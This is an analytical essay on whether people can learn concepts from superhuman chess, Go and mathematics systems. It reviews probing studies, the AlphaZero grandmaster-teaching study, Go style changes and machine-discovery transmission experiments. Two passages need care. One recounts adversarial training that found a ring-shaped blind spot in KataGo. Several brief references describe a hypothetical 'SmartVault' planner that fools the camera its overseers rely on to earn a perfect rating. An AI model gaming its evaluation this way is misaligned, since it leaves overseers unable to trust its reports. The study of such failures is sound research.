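The runs differed, however, on the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, where two of four settled on one reply and two on another. Chess theorists consider the replies about equally good, so AlphaZero's training gave it little reason to prefer either. Self-taught players apparently converge when a wrong choice would hurt their results, but can differ otherwise.

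Some of the probes' errors had a mundane cause. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches an exchange of pieces to the end before it evaluates a position, so its evaluation rules needn't anticipate the capture, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little by itself. Probes also did badly on several concepts about pawns, perhaps because each probe could use only a few activations and a board has many pawns.

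Linear probes can find only concepts that researchers already have, so AlphaZero could have had many others. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, then tried to teach some of its concepts to grandmasters.

The network that McGrath and colleagues probed may not have been superhuman on its own either. AlphaZero combines it with a search through possible continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between chess programs in which AlphaZero was rated 2470 with search and 1992 with the network's evaluations alone. At that gap, AlphaZero with search should score about 94% against AlphaZero without it. So part of AlphaZero's advantage over people came from search, which the probes didn't examine.

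In Go, a system came closer to replacing human concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind describes 40 days of training for AlphaGo Zero, another self-taught program. It discovered the human joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, and later abandoned some of them for sequences that people didn't know. But joseki are meant to give both sides an acceptable result in a corner. AlphaGo Zero found better solutions to a problem that Go players were already trying to solve, which looks more like refinement of their concepts than the loss of them.

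### A chess model whose later layers look less human

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report what looks like replacement within a single network. They studied a 270-million-parameter model that Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict the win probabilities Stockfish 16 assigns to moves. The model plays at grandmaster level in fast online games against people, without search.

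Lomasov and colleagues trained probes to detect six chess concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. In early layers, the probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15, near the output, accuracy had fallen to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers, which drive the model's strong play, move towards alien representations.

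A more ordinary explanation is that the later layers do a different part of the calculation. The model receives a position followed by one candidate move, and outputs the probability of winning after that move. To choose a move, a program repeats this for every legal move and picks the one with the highest probability. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations at the token for the chosen move. By the last layers, those activations need to contain little besides that move's chance of winning. An outpost may have raised the estimate, but computing the output no longer requires a separate record of the outpost.

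This also casts some doubt on the high scores in the early layers, where the activations at that token may still mostly encode the move itself. A move from b2 to b4 is usually a pawn advance, and "advancement of a/b/c pawns" was one of the six concepts. A probe could score well by recognising the move, then do worse in later layers as information about winning displaces information about the move. The third kind of probe read every token and also became less accurate with depth, but it was only 57–67% accurate on standard chess, so its results can't settle the question.

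McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar decline in AlphaZero for threats and material imbalances, but they offered a more modest interpretation. They suggested that the network might have used the information in an intermediate step and then discarded it, or encoded it in a form that linear probes can't read. But checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to detect towards the output, which would be surprising if the later layers used only concepts foreign to people.

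Depth is also a poor measure of playing strength, since all the layers belong to the same model. A better test would apply the same probes to weaker and stronger models. Ruoss and colleagues have published the weights of their models, including a much weaker one with 9 million parameters. If human concepts fade just as quickly in the weaker model's later layers, outperforming people doesn't explain the fading. Researchers could also remove the direction for outposts from an early layer and see whether the model's estimated chance of winning changes as a chess player would expect.

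Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings don't help. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on Chess960, and the best probe for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but in their results it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points. They think the drop suggests that the model relies on memorised patterns, which may be true. But they also report that the model plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so these results are weak evidence about a system that outperforms people.

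### A human concept that a stronger player lacked

Superhuman Go programs show that a system can outperform people and still lack a concept that people have. In Go, a connected group of stones dies when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Starting in 2022, researchers trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and found that it badly misjudged certain large groups that formed a ring around enemy stones. KataGo rated such a group as safe until the group could no longer be saved, although an amateur could see the danger by counting the empty points. A strong amateur learned to exploit this weakness and beat top programs without a computer's help during the games.

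KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and other researchers tried training against a series of new attackers and changing the network's design. These repairs made the original attack much less effective, but new variations of it still worked.

In Go, the number of empty points around a group of stones is a very compact summary, and whether the group survives depends on it. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that a very strong player would track this number reliably. KataGo seems to have relied on something that works in nearly all the positions that arise between good players but fails when an opponent deliberately builds a ring. This fits the description of a messy shortcut better than anything in the chess studies does.

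A milder interpretation is that KataGo has the right concept but can fail to apply it around a loop, because its network passes information between neighbouring points and can fail to track where a ring begins. But neither repeated training nor a different network design removed the problem.

A student who learned to judge groups by imitating KataGo would pick up its mistake, but she would catch it if she also counted empty points. So a person reviewing a superhuman system's plan shouldn't give up her own concepts just because the system performs better without them. The attackers, like the SmartVault's planner, searched for failures that KataGo's record against ordinary opponents had not revealed.

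### Familiar ideas in AI-written proofs

Mathematics shows an AI system's ideas more directly, because a proof has to explain why a result is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that about 42% of the manuscripts come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

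Nobody appears to have systematically assessed how many of these proofs use known ideas, how many use new ones, and how many rest on arguments that nobody can yet summarise. There are only comments from mathematicians about particular results.

Several of them recognised the ideas. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from Roman Sauer, who found one of his favourite tricks in solutions to two problems he thought were extremely different. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that an AI proof in his field starts where his 2016 paper stopped. The proof goes further by using techniques that he thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew between them.

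The most celebrated manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and the manuscript contains a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, it introduces a new sieve (a method for sifting whole numbers), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

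Comments on an earlier result were similar. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credited the result to the model's patience in trying approaches that people may have dismissed and its familiarity with a vast range of technical methods. An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted says the proof applied existing ideas from several fields and introduced no new techniques.

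We can see what a digested AI proof looks like in Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero unusually close to 1 in one of the zeta function's relatives. Each of these relatives comes with a rule χ that assigns +1 or −1 to almost every prime. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. If such a zero existed, χ would assign −1 to most primes over a long range. Mathematicians have known this step for a long time.
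2. Construct a particular table of numbers whose determinant yields a whole number D that is not zero.
3. The entries of the table are small enough that log |D| is at most about 13/16 of a certain quantity T.
4. Many of the primes with χ(p) = −1 must divide D many times over. If they make up nearly all the primes, log |D| has to be close to T or larger.
5. Both bounds can't hold, so no zero can be that close to 1.

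Banks describes this as a kind of argument familiar from transcendence theory, a branch of number theory. He wrote a first draft of his account with Claude's help, checked every line himself, and asks others to check it independently. If he is right, a number theorist can follow and reuse the argument, and the outline requires only concepts that mathematicians already had.

This is encouraging for teaching but weak evidence for premise 3, because the model learned from mathematicians' papers and worked on problems that mathematicians had posed. Experts also tend to understand the proofs closest to their own work first, so the early comments are an unrepresentative sample.

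### Proofs that nobody has digested

Other mathematicians couldn't follow the work well enough to recognise anything in it. The preprint *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of the 722 manuscripts as unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, expects it will take months to check the results he cares about and try to understand them.

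But a familiar argument can also be hard to follow if it is badly written. Banks found OpenAI's proof terse but still wrote it out in full. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked groups of outside experts to write the explanations for some of its later results.

The most extreme case so far is from November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that the steps were valid, but they still had to work out why the proof worked. The proof's length is a poor guide to how strange its ideas are, because Lean spells out details that a paper would skip. Alessandro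 Maria Masullo has also drafted a 900-page proof without AI. If both proofs hold up, mathematicians will be able to check whether a person and an AI system reached the same theorem through the same ideas. That would test premise 3 much better than a collection of first impressions.

People can use results they don't understand. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 claim and derives a new bound from it without examining the proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument itself, but OpenAI's Codex helped find the improvements, so it's hard to tell how much of the argument people have understood.

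Relying on a checked result also brings back the problem in premise 5. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the October collection as a whole. Similarly, if the SmartVault system proved that its plan satisfied some formal definition of "safe", the person in front of it would still have to check that the definition matched what they meant by the word.

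Even a clear proof doesn't explain how its author knew what to try. If the model has learned something general about which approaches are worth pursuing, that may be the concept people most need, but a mathematician could master every proof in the collection without learning it. OpenAI published a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, and Yuen found the document about the reasoning behind the proof in his field "interesting but opaque".

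## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go systems

A chess player can look up a program's best move in any position, but to apply the program's knowledge to new positions herself, she needs the concept behind the move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's best players. They first described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. The study directly tests premise 4 because it aimed at concepts in M − H, the ones machines have and people lack.

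### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices between lines of play in place of the labelled examples that linear probes need. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and chooses one line. If that line is clearly better than another, some property of its positions may explain why, so the researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations that tracks this property.

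Write z_t⁺ for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z_t⁻ for the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise |v|₁ such that v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t

Here |v|₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so that v depends on only a few activations. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the search has to demand some positive difference.)

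Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (3, 5) after the chosen moves and (1, 6) after the rejected ones. Either a higher first activation or a lower second one could explain the choice. In another comparison, the activations are (4, 2) after the chosen moves and (2, 1) after the rejected ones. The first activation is again higher after the chosen moves, but now the second is too, so the simplest vector that explains both choices uses only the first.

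Schut and colleagues added comparisons by using rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line. They also reversed the inequality to allow for concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, researchers took positions from its games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

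They searched two layers near the end of the network, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that grandmasters' games lacked. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The raw board positions spanned nearly equal numbers (728 and 730). This is rather indirect evidence of new concepts, because unusual positions alone could spread out the activations.

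### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The search produces many vectors, including some for familiar concepts and some that fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the vectors that AlphaZero could teach to another network. For each vector they collected **prototypes**, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, and trained it on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the finished AlphaZero. Finally, they measured the share of new prototypes on which both networks preferred the same move.

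Students that practised on a concept's prototypes learned the concept faster than students that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes helped a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But the students that practised on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit was probably not specific to the concept.

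A suitable student must not already have learned the concept. Schut and colleagues therefore chose the latest saved version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, and they report that this rule removed 97.6% of the concepts. A concept could fail the rule because even weak versions of AlphaZero agreed with the finished one too often, so the figure doesn't show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Schut and colleagues don't report how many concepts a student was trained on but failed to learn.

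Passing this filter is also weak evidence that people can learn a concept. In the results that Schut and colleagues plot, the student was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 steps into training. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero had only begun to learn the value of the pieces at about that stage.

The other filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues took k directions that summarise the activations from human games, rebuilt the concept vector from them as closely as possible, and measured the error. They did the same with AlphaZero's games and compared the two:

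novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Together, the filters keep about 17 or 18 of every thousand concepts.

The comparison probably favours AlphaZero's games, because the vectors came from positions in those games. It also depends on what appears in human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that she rarely gets to play. So people could already know a concept that passes the filter.

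### Three phases with four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the preprint. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players studied the same ones. There were three phases:

1. The player chose a move in four positions per concept and wrote down the reasoning.
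2. The player saw the same positions again, this time with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated.
3. The player chose moves in about four new positions per concept.

Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They never described the concepts in words or told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. They relied on the grandmasters' ability to pick up a pattern from examples, as chess students do with themed puzzles.

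The preprint reports that the four players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. A player with three concepts had 12 puzzles in a phase, and the player with four had 16. So 42% is 5 out of 12, and the rise from 38 to 44% is a single puzzle, from 6 out of 16 to 7. The 2025 version gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Extra puzzles solved |
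|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |

The fourth player's last phase has 15 puzzles in this version. That would make the gain 9 percentage points, though the 2025 version still lists it as 6.

### A concept that one player learned and another that did not transfer

One player solved none of the four puzzles for a particular concept before the lesson and two of the four after it. In one of the early puzzles, the player put White's bishop on e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

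The pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, although White seems to have gained nothing from it. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. By the usual count, White gives up 9 points for 6. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would leave White in a losing position.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn beside White's own king. The player called this idea "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to reach long-term aims, often by moving pieces to better squares. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

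They also tried to relate the concept to ones that people have already named. In a graph of how often concepts occur together and how strongly they are connected, it was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a student some idea of where to start, but they wouldn't let her recognise a new example.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also describes a concept that the player who studied it didn't learn, in which AlphaZero prioritizes space over material. Material means a side's pieces and pawns, and space is the area in which they can move freely. Strong players already know that space can be worth a pawn. The hard part may be judging when it is, and four worked examples might not be enough to teach that.

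### How much the scores show

All four players improved. If the lessons had no effect, each player would have had less than an even chance of improving, so the chance of all four improving would have been less than 1 in 16. But most of the individual gains were small. Someone with a constant one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle would often score at least two puzzles higher or lower on a second set of 12.

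The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is too small to fit the counts. The smallest possible value is about 0.32, which would require the players to gain two puzzles on five concepts and one on three, stay level on three, and lose one on each of the other two.

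With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still pass the usual significance test, but by a much smaller margin. That test also treats the 13 results as independent, although each player produced three or four of them.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues presented the work as showing that people can extract and learn such knowledge. They were more cautious in the 2025 version, where they called the teaching study a proof of concept and wrote that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

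A larger study would also need a control group. Schut and colleagues point out that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves of any kind. A player who noticed that the natural move was usually wrong could do better just by avoiding it. Schut and colleagues think experienced grandmasters are less susceptible to this because they look for hidden ideas all the time.

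The study had no control group of grandmasters who got an equally long lesson on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, so it's impossible to tell how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the particular concepts. The student networks did have a control of this kind.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is so strong, but another move may be almost as good, and one of the grandmasters disputed AlphaZero's choice in a puzzle that the preprint describes.

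Scoring by agreement also complicates R, the share of a system's advantage that people acquire. Together, the players missed 75% of the puzzles before the lesson and 53% after it. AlphaZero missed none, because its own moves were the answers, so

R = (75 − 53) / (75 − 0) ≈ 0.29

A fairer version would have a stronger program judge everybody's moves, AlphaZero's included.

The blogger on Lichess doubts that the players lacked the concepts. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, and a grandmaster may well consider it in the bishop puzzle but miss the queen sacrifice several moves later that makes it work. In that case, AlphaZero's advantage is in calculation. This seems plausible, though a concept could still help a player who calculates less to choose which lines to examine.

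Researchers could help settle the matter by mixing in positions that look right for a concept but aren't, such as ones where provoking the pawn's advance is a mistake, and asking players to explain each plan before they calculate it. A player who had only learned to expect surprising moves would provoke the advance anyway.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, but without experimental control. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began training with neural network programs every day, and their games are on public record. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in games from 1980 to 2026.

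Some studies have linked exposure to AI in board games with better and more novel moves. Others found that players had converged on fewer patterns, and that professional openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then settled down. All of this could happen whether players were learning concepts or memorising moves.

Cerioli and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when the fate of one area of the board depends on what happens in many others. They used KataGo to predict who will end up owning each point. Then they added a stone at random, looked at how the predictions changed, and repeated this many times. Two groups of stones, or a group and a contested area, get a strong link if they are close together and their predicted ownership tends to shift at the same time:

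w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δ_i Δ_j| · √(E_i E_j) / 19

Here d is the distance between i and j, L sets how quickly influence fades with distance, and Δ_i is the change in predicted ownership around i. The factors E_i and E_j adjust for the empty points next to a group and the size of a contested area, and 19 is the width of the board.

The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links. If six groups form three separate pairs, each with a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. If links of the same strength join every group to every other, the tension is 5, because a single move can affect all six.

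Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 games for each four-year period. The total was roughly constant from 1980 to 2007. It started to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Tension in professional games since 2016 is close to that of Leela Zero, a strong neural network program, though Leela Zero's is slightly higher in the middle of the game.

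The rise began eight years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo can't explain how it started. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006 and also searched trees of possible moves. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, so professionals had much less reason to learn from them. The mix of players and tournaments may also have changed, or professional style may already have been moving in this direction. There is no comparison group of professionals who never used AI, so it's hard to tell how much of the later rise would have happened without it.

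General improvement is a less likely explanation. Beginners start messy local fights that leave many groups in danger, so tension falls as amateurs improve. If professionals had only improved in the same way, the tension in their games should have fallen too.

### Learning a concept or copying moves

Cerioli and colleagues measured how far each move was from the previous one, how close it was to the edge, and whether it touched an opposing stone. In a mixed set of games from computer tournaments, programs played further from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact. If professionals had simply copied the programs, they should have come to play more like them on these measures, but since 2016 they have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that a change in simple habits is unlikely to explain the higher tension.

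This is weaker evidence against copying than it looks. The computer tournaments included programs of very uneven strength, and professionals had no reason to imitate the weaker ones. Leela Zero's play was already close to human play on these measures, so copying a program like it would hardly have changed a player's results.

Copied openings could also raise the tension later in a game. A professional who memorises a program's opening that leaves several groups unsettled will have a more entangled middle game, even if she has learned nothing general about entangled positions. In balanced positions, professionals make more errors as the middle game goes on, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to play more complex positions but still handle them less well than programs do.

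Two explanations fit that pattern equally well. Professionals may have adopted the programs' moves more fully than their judgement, or they may have learned the concepts but still be unable to calculate as far. Game records alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a player can make the same move from memory or from understanding. Players can also follow an endgame database, which lists perfect moves for positions with few pieces, without knowing why the moves work.

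To find out, researchers would have to test professionals on positions unlike any they had prepared with a program, and compare them with equally strong players who had prepared less. Players from before 2016 could provide a baseline only if someone had given them the same positions at the time.

### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem. Remembering a teacher's moves was of little use in its task, because learners had to apply the strategy to puzzles they hadn't seen.

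Each puzzle was a network of 12 points joined by 30 links, and each link was worth between −50 and 400 points. A player made ten moves and could see only the links that led out of her current point. A player who always took the best immediate reward might collect 200 points a move. The 400-point links lay beyond at least three losses of 50, which few people would accept without knowing what came next. The best possible totals for the two strategies were

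immediate rewards: 10 × 200 = 2,000

early losses: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

A small learning program found the better strategy after about five minutes of training. Like the human players, it saw only the links leading out of its current point and started by taking immediate rewards. But it could practise on far more puzzles than a person in the same time.

Brinkmann and colleagues arranged 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, knowing that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's solutions to four puzzles, repeated each solution, and tried the same puzzle themselves. Then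 they solved four new puzzles, and the next generation could learn from their solutions.

None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 found it, and four others learned it from that person. The strategy reached people in all 15 populations that started with machines. In nine of them, it lasted until the final generation, when the machines had been gone for four generations.

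A strategy "lasted" if at least some players in each generation used it. The populations that had started with machines scored about 405 points higher than the others in the second generation and 229 points higher in the last. Part of the advantage may have been lost over the generations, though the 229-point figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 72 to 407).

Players also wrote down how they approached the task, though nobody in the next generation saw these notes. About 30% to 50% of each later generation in the populations that had started with machines described accepting losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the other populations. Someone who can state this rule and use it on a new network has learned more than a set of moves to copy.

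This experiment gives much stronger evidence of learning than the chess study, because it had a control group and over a thousand participants. But the concept was much less novel, since everybody already knows that accepting a loss now can lead to a larger gain later. The players didn't know that this was true of these networks, or that the gain was large enough to make up for the loss. The experiment shows that people can keep a discovery they would rarely make themselves, but it doesn't show whether they could have learned a concept that was new to them.

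The experiment also shows how a group can keep a strategy that many of its members fail to learn. Suppose each learner has a 30% chance of learning it from a skilled player. With one learner per generation, the strategy has less than a 1% chance of surviving four generations (0.3⁴). If each generation has eight learners, and all of them find a skilled player to learn from, there is about a 94% chance that at least one succeeds, and about a 79% chance that the strategy survives four generations. In simulations, Brinkmann and colleagues found that machines made a lasting difference only when people used other players' scores to choose whom to learn from.

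Relying on scores works when the scores are accurate. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% of players in the populations with machines chose to learn from a machine, because the machines visibly did better. In chess and Go, the results of games are an equally reliable measure. The person in front of the SmartVault has no such measure, because a plan that fools the camera earns a perfect rating. Even if a community of experts helped her, they could end up learning from the system's most successful deceptions.

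The experiment also doesn't show how often people can learn what machines discover, because Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted the task until the strategy was hard to find but easy to learn. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without a machine's help. When a strategy depended on a long and precise sequence of actions, they could not learn it or pass it on. Brinkmann and colleagues place AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold, among the discoveries that people can't learn from for now. Its predictions are superhuman, but people have yet to gain a new intuition about proteins from them.

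## When a concept is too complex to teach

In the pilot studies for the experiment on machine discoveries, people couldn't learn a strategy that required a long and precise sequence of actions. A concept can also be too complex for a person to learn even if the world determines it and every capable learner would find it. A person's genome, for example, is close to a natural latent over her cells, because it can be recovered from any one cell and explains much of what the cells have in common. It is also compact, with about three billion letters for a body of tens of trillions of cells. But reading those letters aloud at five a second would take about 19 years without a break, and the reader would remember almost none of them.

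### Short for a machine, long for a person

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting a pattern as real only if it has a description shorter than a list of every case. The length of such a description has two parts:

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

Here D is the data, L(H) is the length of the rule H, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the rule leaves out, such as a list of exceptions.

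Suppose a billion cases each have a yes-or-no answer, so listing the answers takes a billion bits. A rule 100 million bits long gets 99.9% of them right, and listing the million exceptions takes about 11 million more bits. Together, the rule and the exceptions are about a ninth as long as the full list, so the pattern is real and worth storing in a machine, but a person would have to memorise a rule as long as about twenty novels.

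Human theories are usually far shorter than that. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that this is partly because people have to show others that they understand something and pass that understanding on, which favours simple principles. An AI system that only has to predict doesn't face this pressure, so it could settle on a summary that is efficient for prediction but that nobody could teach in a lecture.

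### How difficulty grows with length

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested how the length of a rule affects people. He showed them drawings of amoebas and asked them to learn which ones belonged to a new species. Suppose the nucleus of each amoeba is large or small, dark or light, and round or square. That makes eight kinds of amoeba, and a species might include any four of them. Listing the four in full takes 12 mentions of a feature, but a rule can be shorter:

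| Rule for the species | Mentions of a feature |
|---|---|
| Small | 1 |
| Large and dark, or small and light | 4 |
| Large and either dark or round but not both, or small and either both or neither | 10 |

Species with four members out of eight come in six types. A 1961 study found that people learn the first type in the table most easily, then the second, then the next three, which are about equally hard, and then the last. The lengths Feldman calculated for the six types, 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, match that order exactly.

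He then tested 41 types of concept on 215 people. For a species with four members, they had 20 seconds to study all the examples and non-examples before classifying each amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell steadily as the shortest rule got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in the results.

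Some of Feldman's lengths are wrong, though, because he used approximate methods. No practical method is guaranteed to find the shortest rule for every concept. For the third type, he gives the rule "small and not both dark and round, or large, light and round", which has six mentions. But "small and square, or light and round" picks out the same four amoebas with only four mentions. The fourth type also has a shorter rule, with five mentions. With these corrections, the second and third types have equally short rules although people find the third harder, so length no longer predicts the order of difficulty exactly, but the broad trend remains.

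In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the finding important but noted that it covered a restricted kind of concept. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) later found that description length also accounted well for how people learn categories that vary along two dimensions, including very irregular ones.

These lengths depend on the vocabulary. As Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) explain, this research measured how complex a concept is when it is built from simple perceptual features. Someone who knows what an even number is can describe the hardest species in the table as "an even number of the features large, dark and round", counting zero as even. A machine with a useful concept that people lack could therefore have a short description of something that takes people pages to describe.

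### Perfect play that nobody could turn into rules

A chess endgame database covers every arrangement of a few pieces. A computer builds it by working backwards from the positions that are already won. It marks those, then the positions from which the stronger side can move to a marked one, then the positions in which every move by the defender leads to a marked one. It repeats the last two steps until there are no new positions to mark. Five pieces can stand on the board in up to 64⁵ ways, or about a billion.

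Chess experts used to think that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a defensive set-up called the Kling–Horwitz position. In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a database to prove that the bishops generally win, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. John Roycroft, an authority on endgames, tried to master the ending. Anyone with the database could look up a perfect answer to any question about a single position, but experts couldn't reduce those answers to rules that a player could follow.

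A compact concept may still exist. In one sense, the database already has a very compact description, because the rules of chess and the instructions for building the database fit into a short computer program that reproduces every entry. A person could understand that program in an afternoon but couldn't run it in her head. The experts needed a description that was both short and quick to apply.

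Such a description may still exist. Feldman's methods missed a shorter rule for eight amoebas, and finding a short rule for a billion chess positions is much harder. Some endings with large databases have simple methods. For example, beginners can learn in one lesson to win with a king and rook against a lone king by confining it to a smaller and smaller part of the board. A player also needs only a reliable way to win, which may take fewer rules than the fastest way.

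People can also learn patterns that nobody has managed to write down. Michie (1982), a computer scientist, described patterns in the chess ending of rook against knight that masters recognise easily but that were "effectively impossible to program". A program called ID3 could learn such patterns from examples and express them as decision trees, which are branching series of questions. But *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) recounts that ID3's trees for endgames were so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding them. So a pattern can be easier to learn through practice than the length of its written rule would suggest, at least when people can see the pattern on the board.

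### A standard that includes the pupil

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the same data alone. This comparison with self-study is the kind of control that the grandmaster study lacked.

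Muggleton and colleagues tested this standard with inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Participants couldn't learn a relational concept from examples, but they could correctly apply the program's definition of it. This is good evidence that some concepts are hard to discover but easy to understand once stated.

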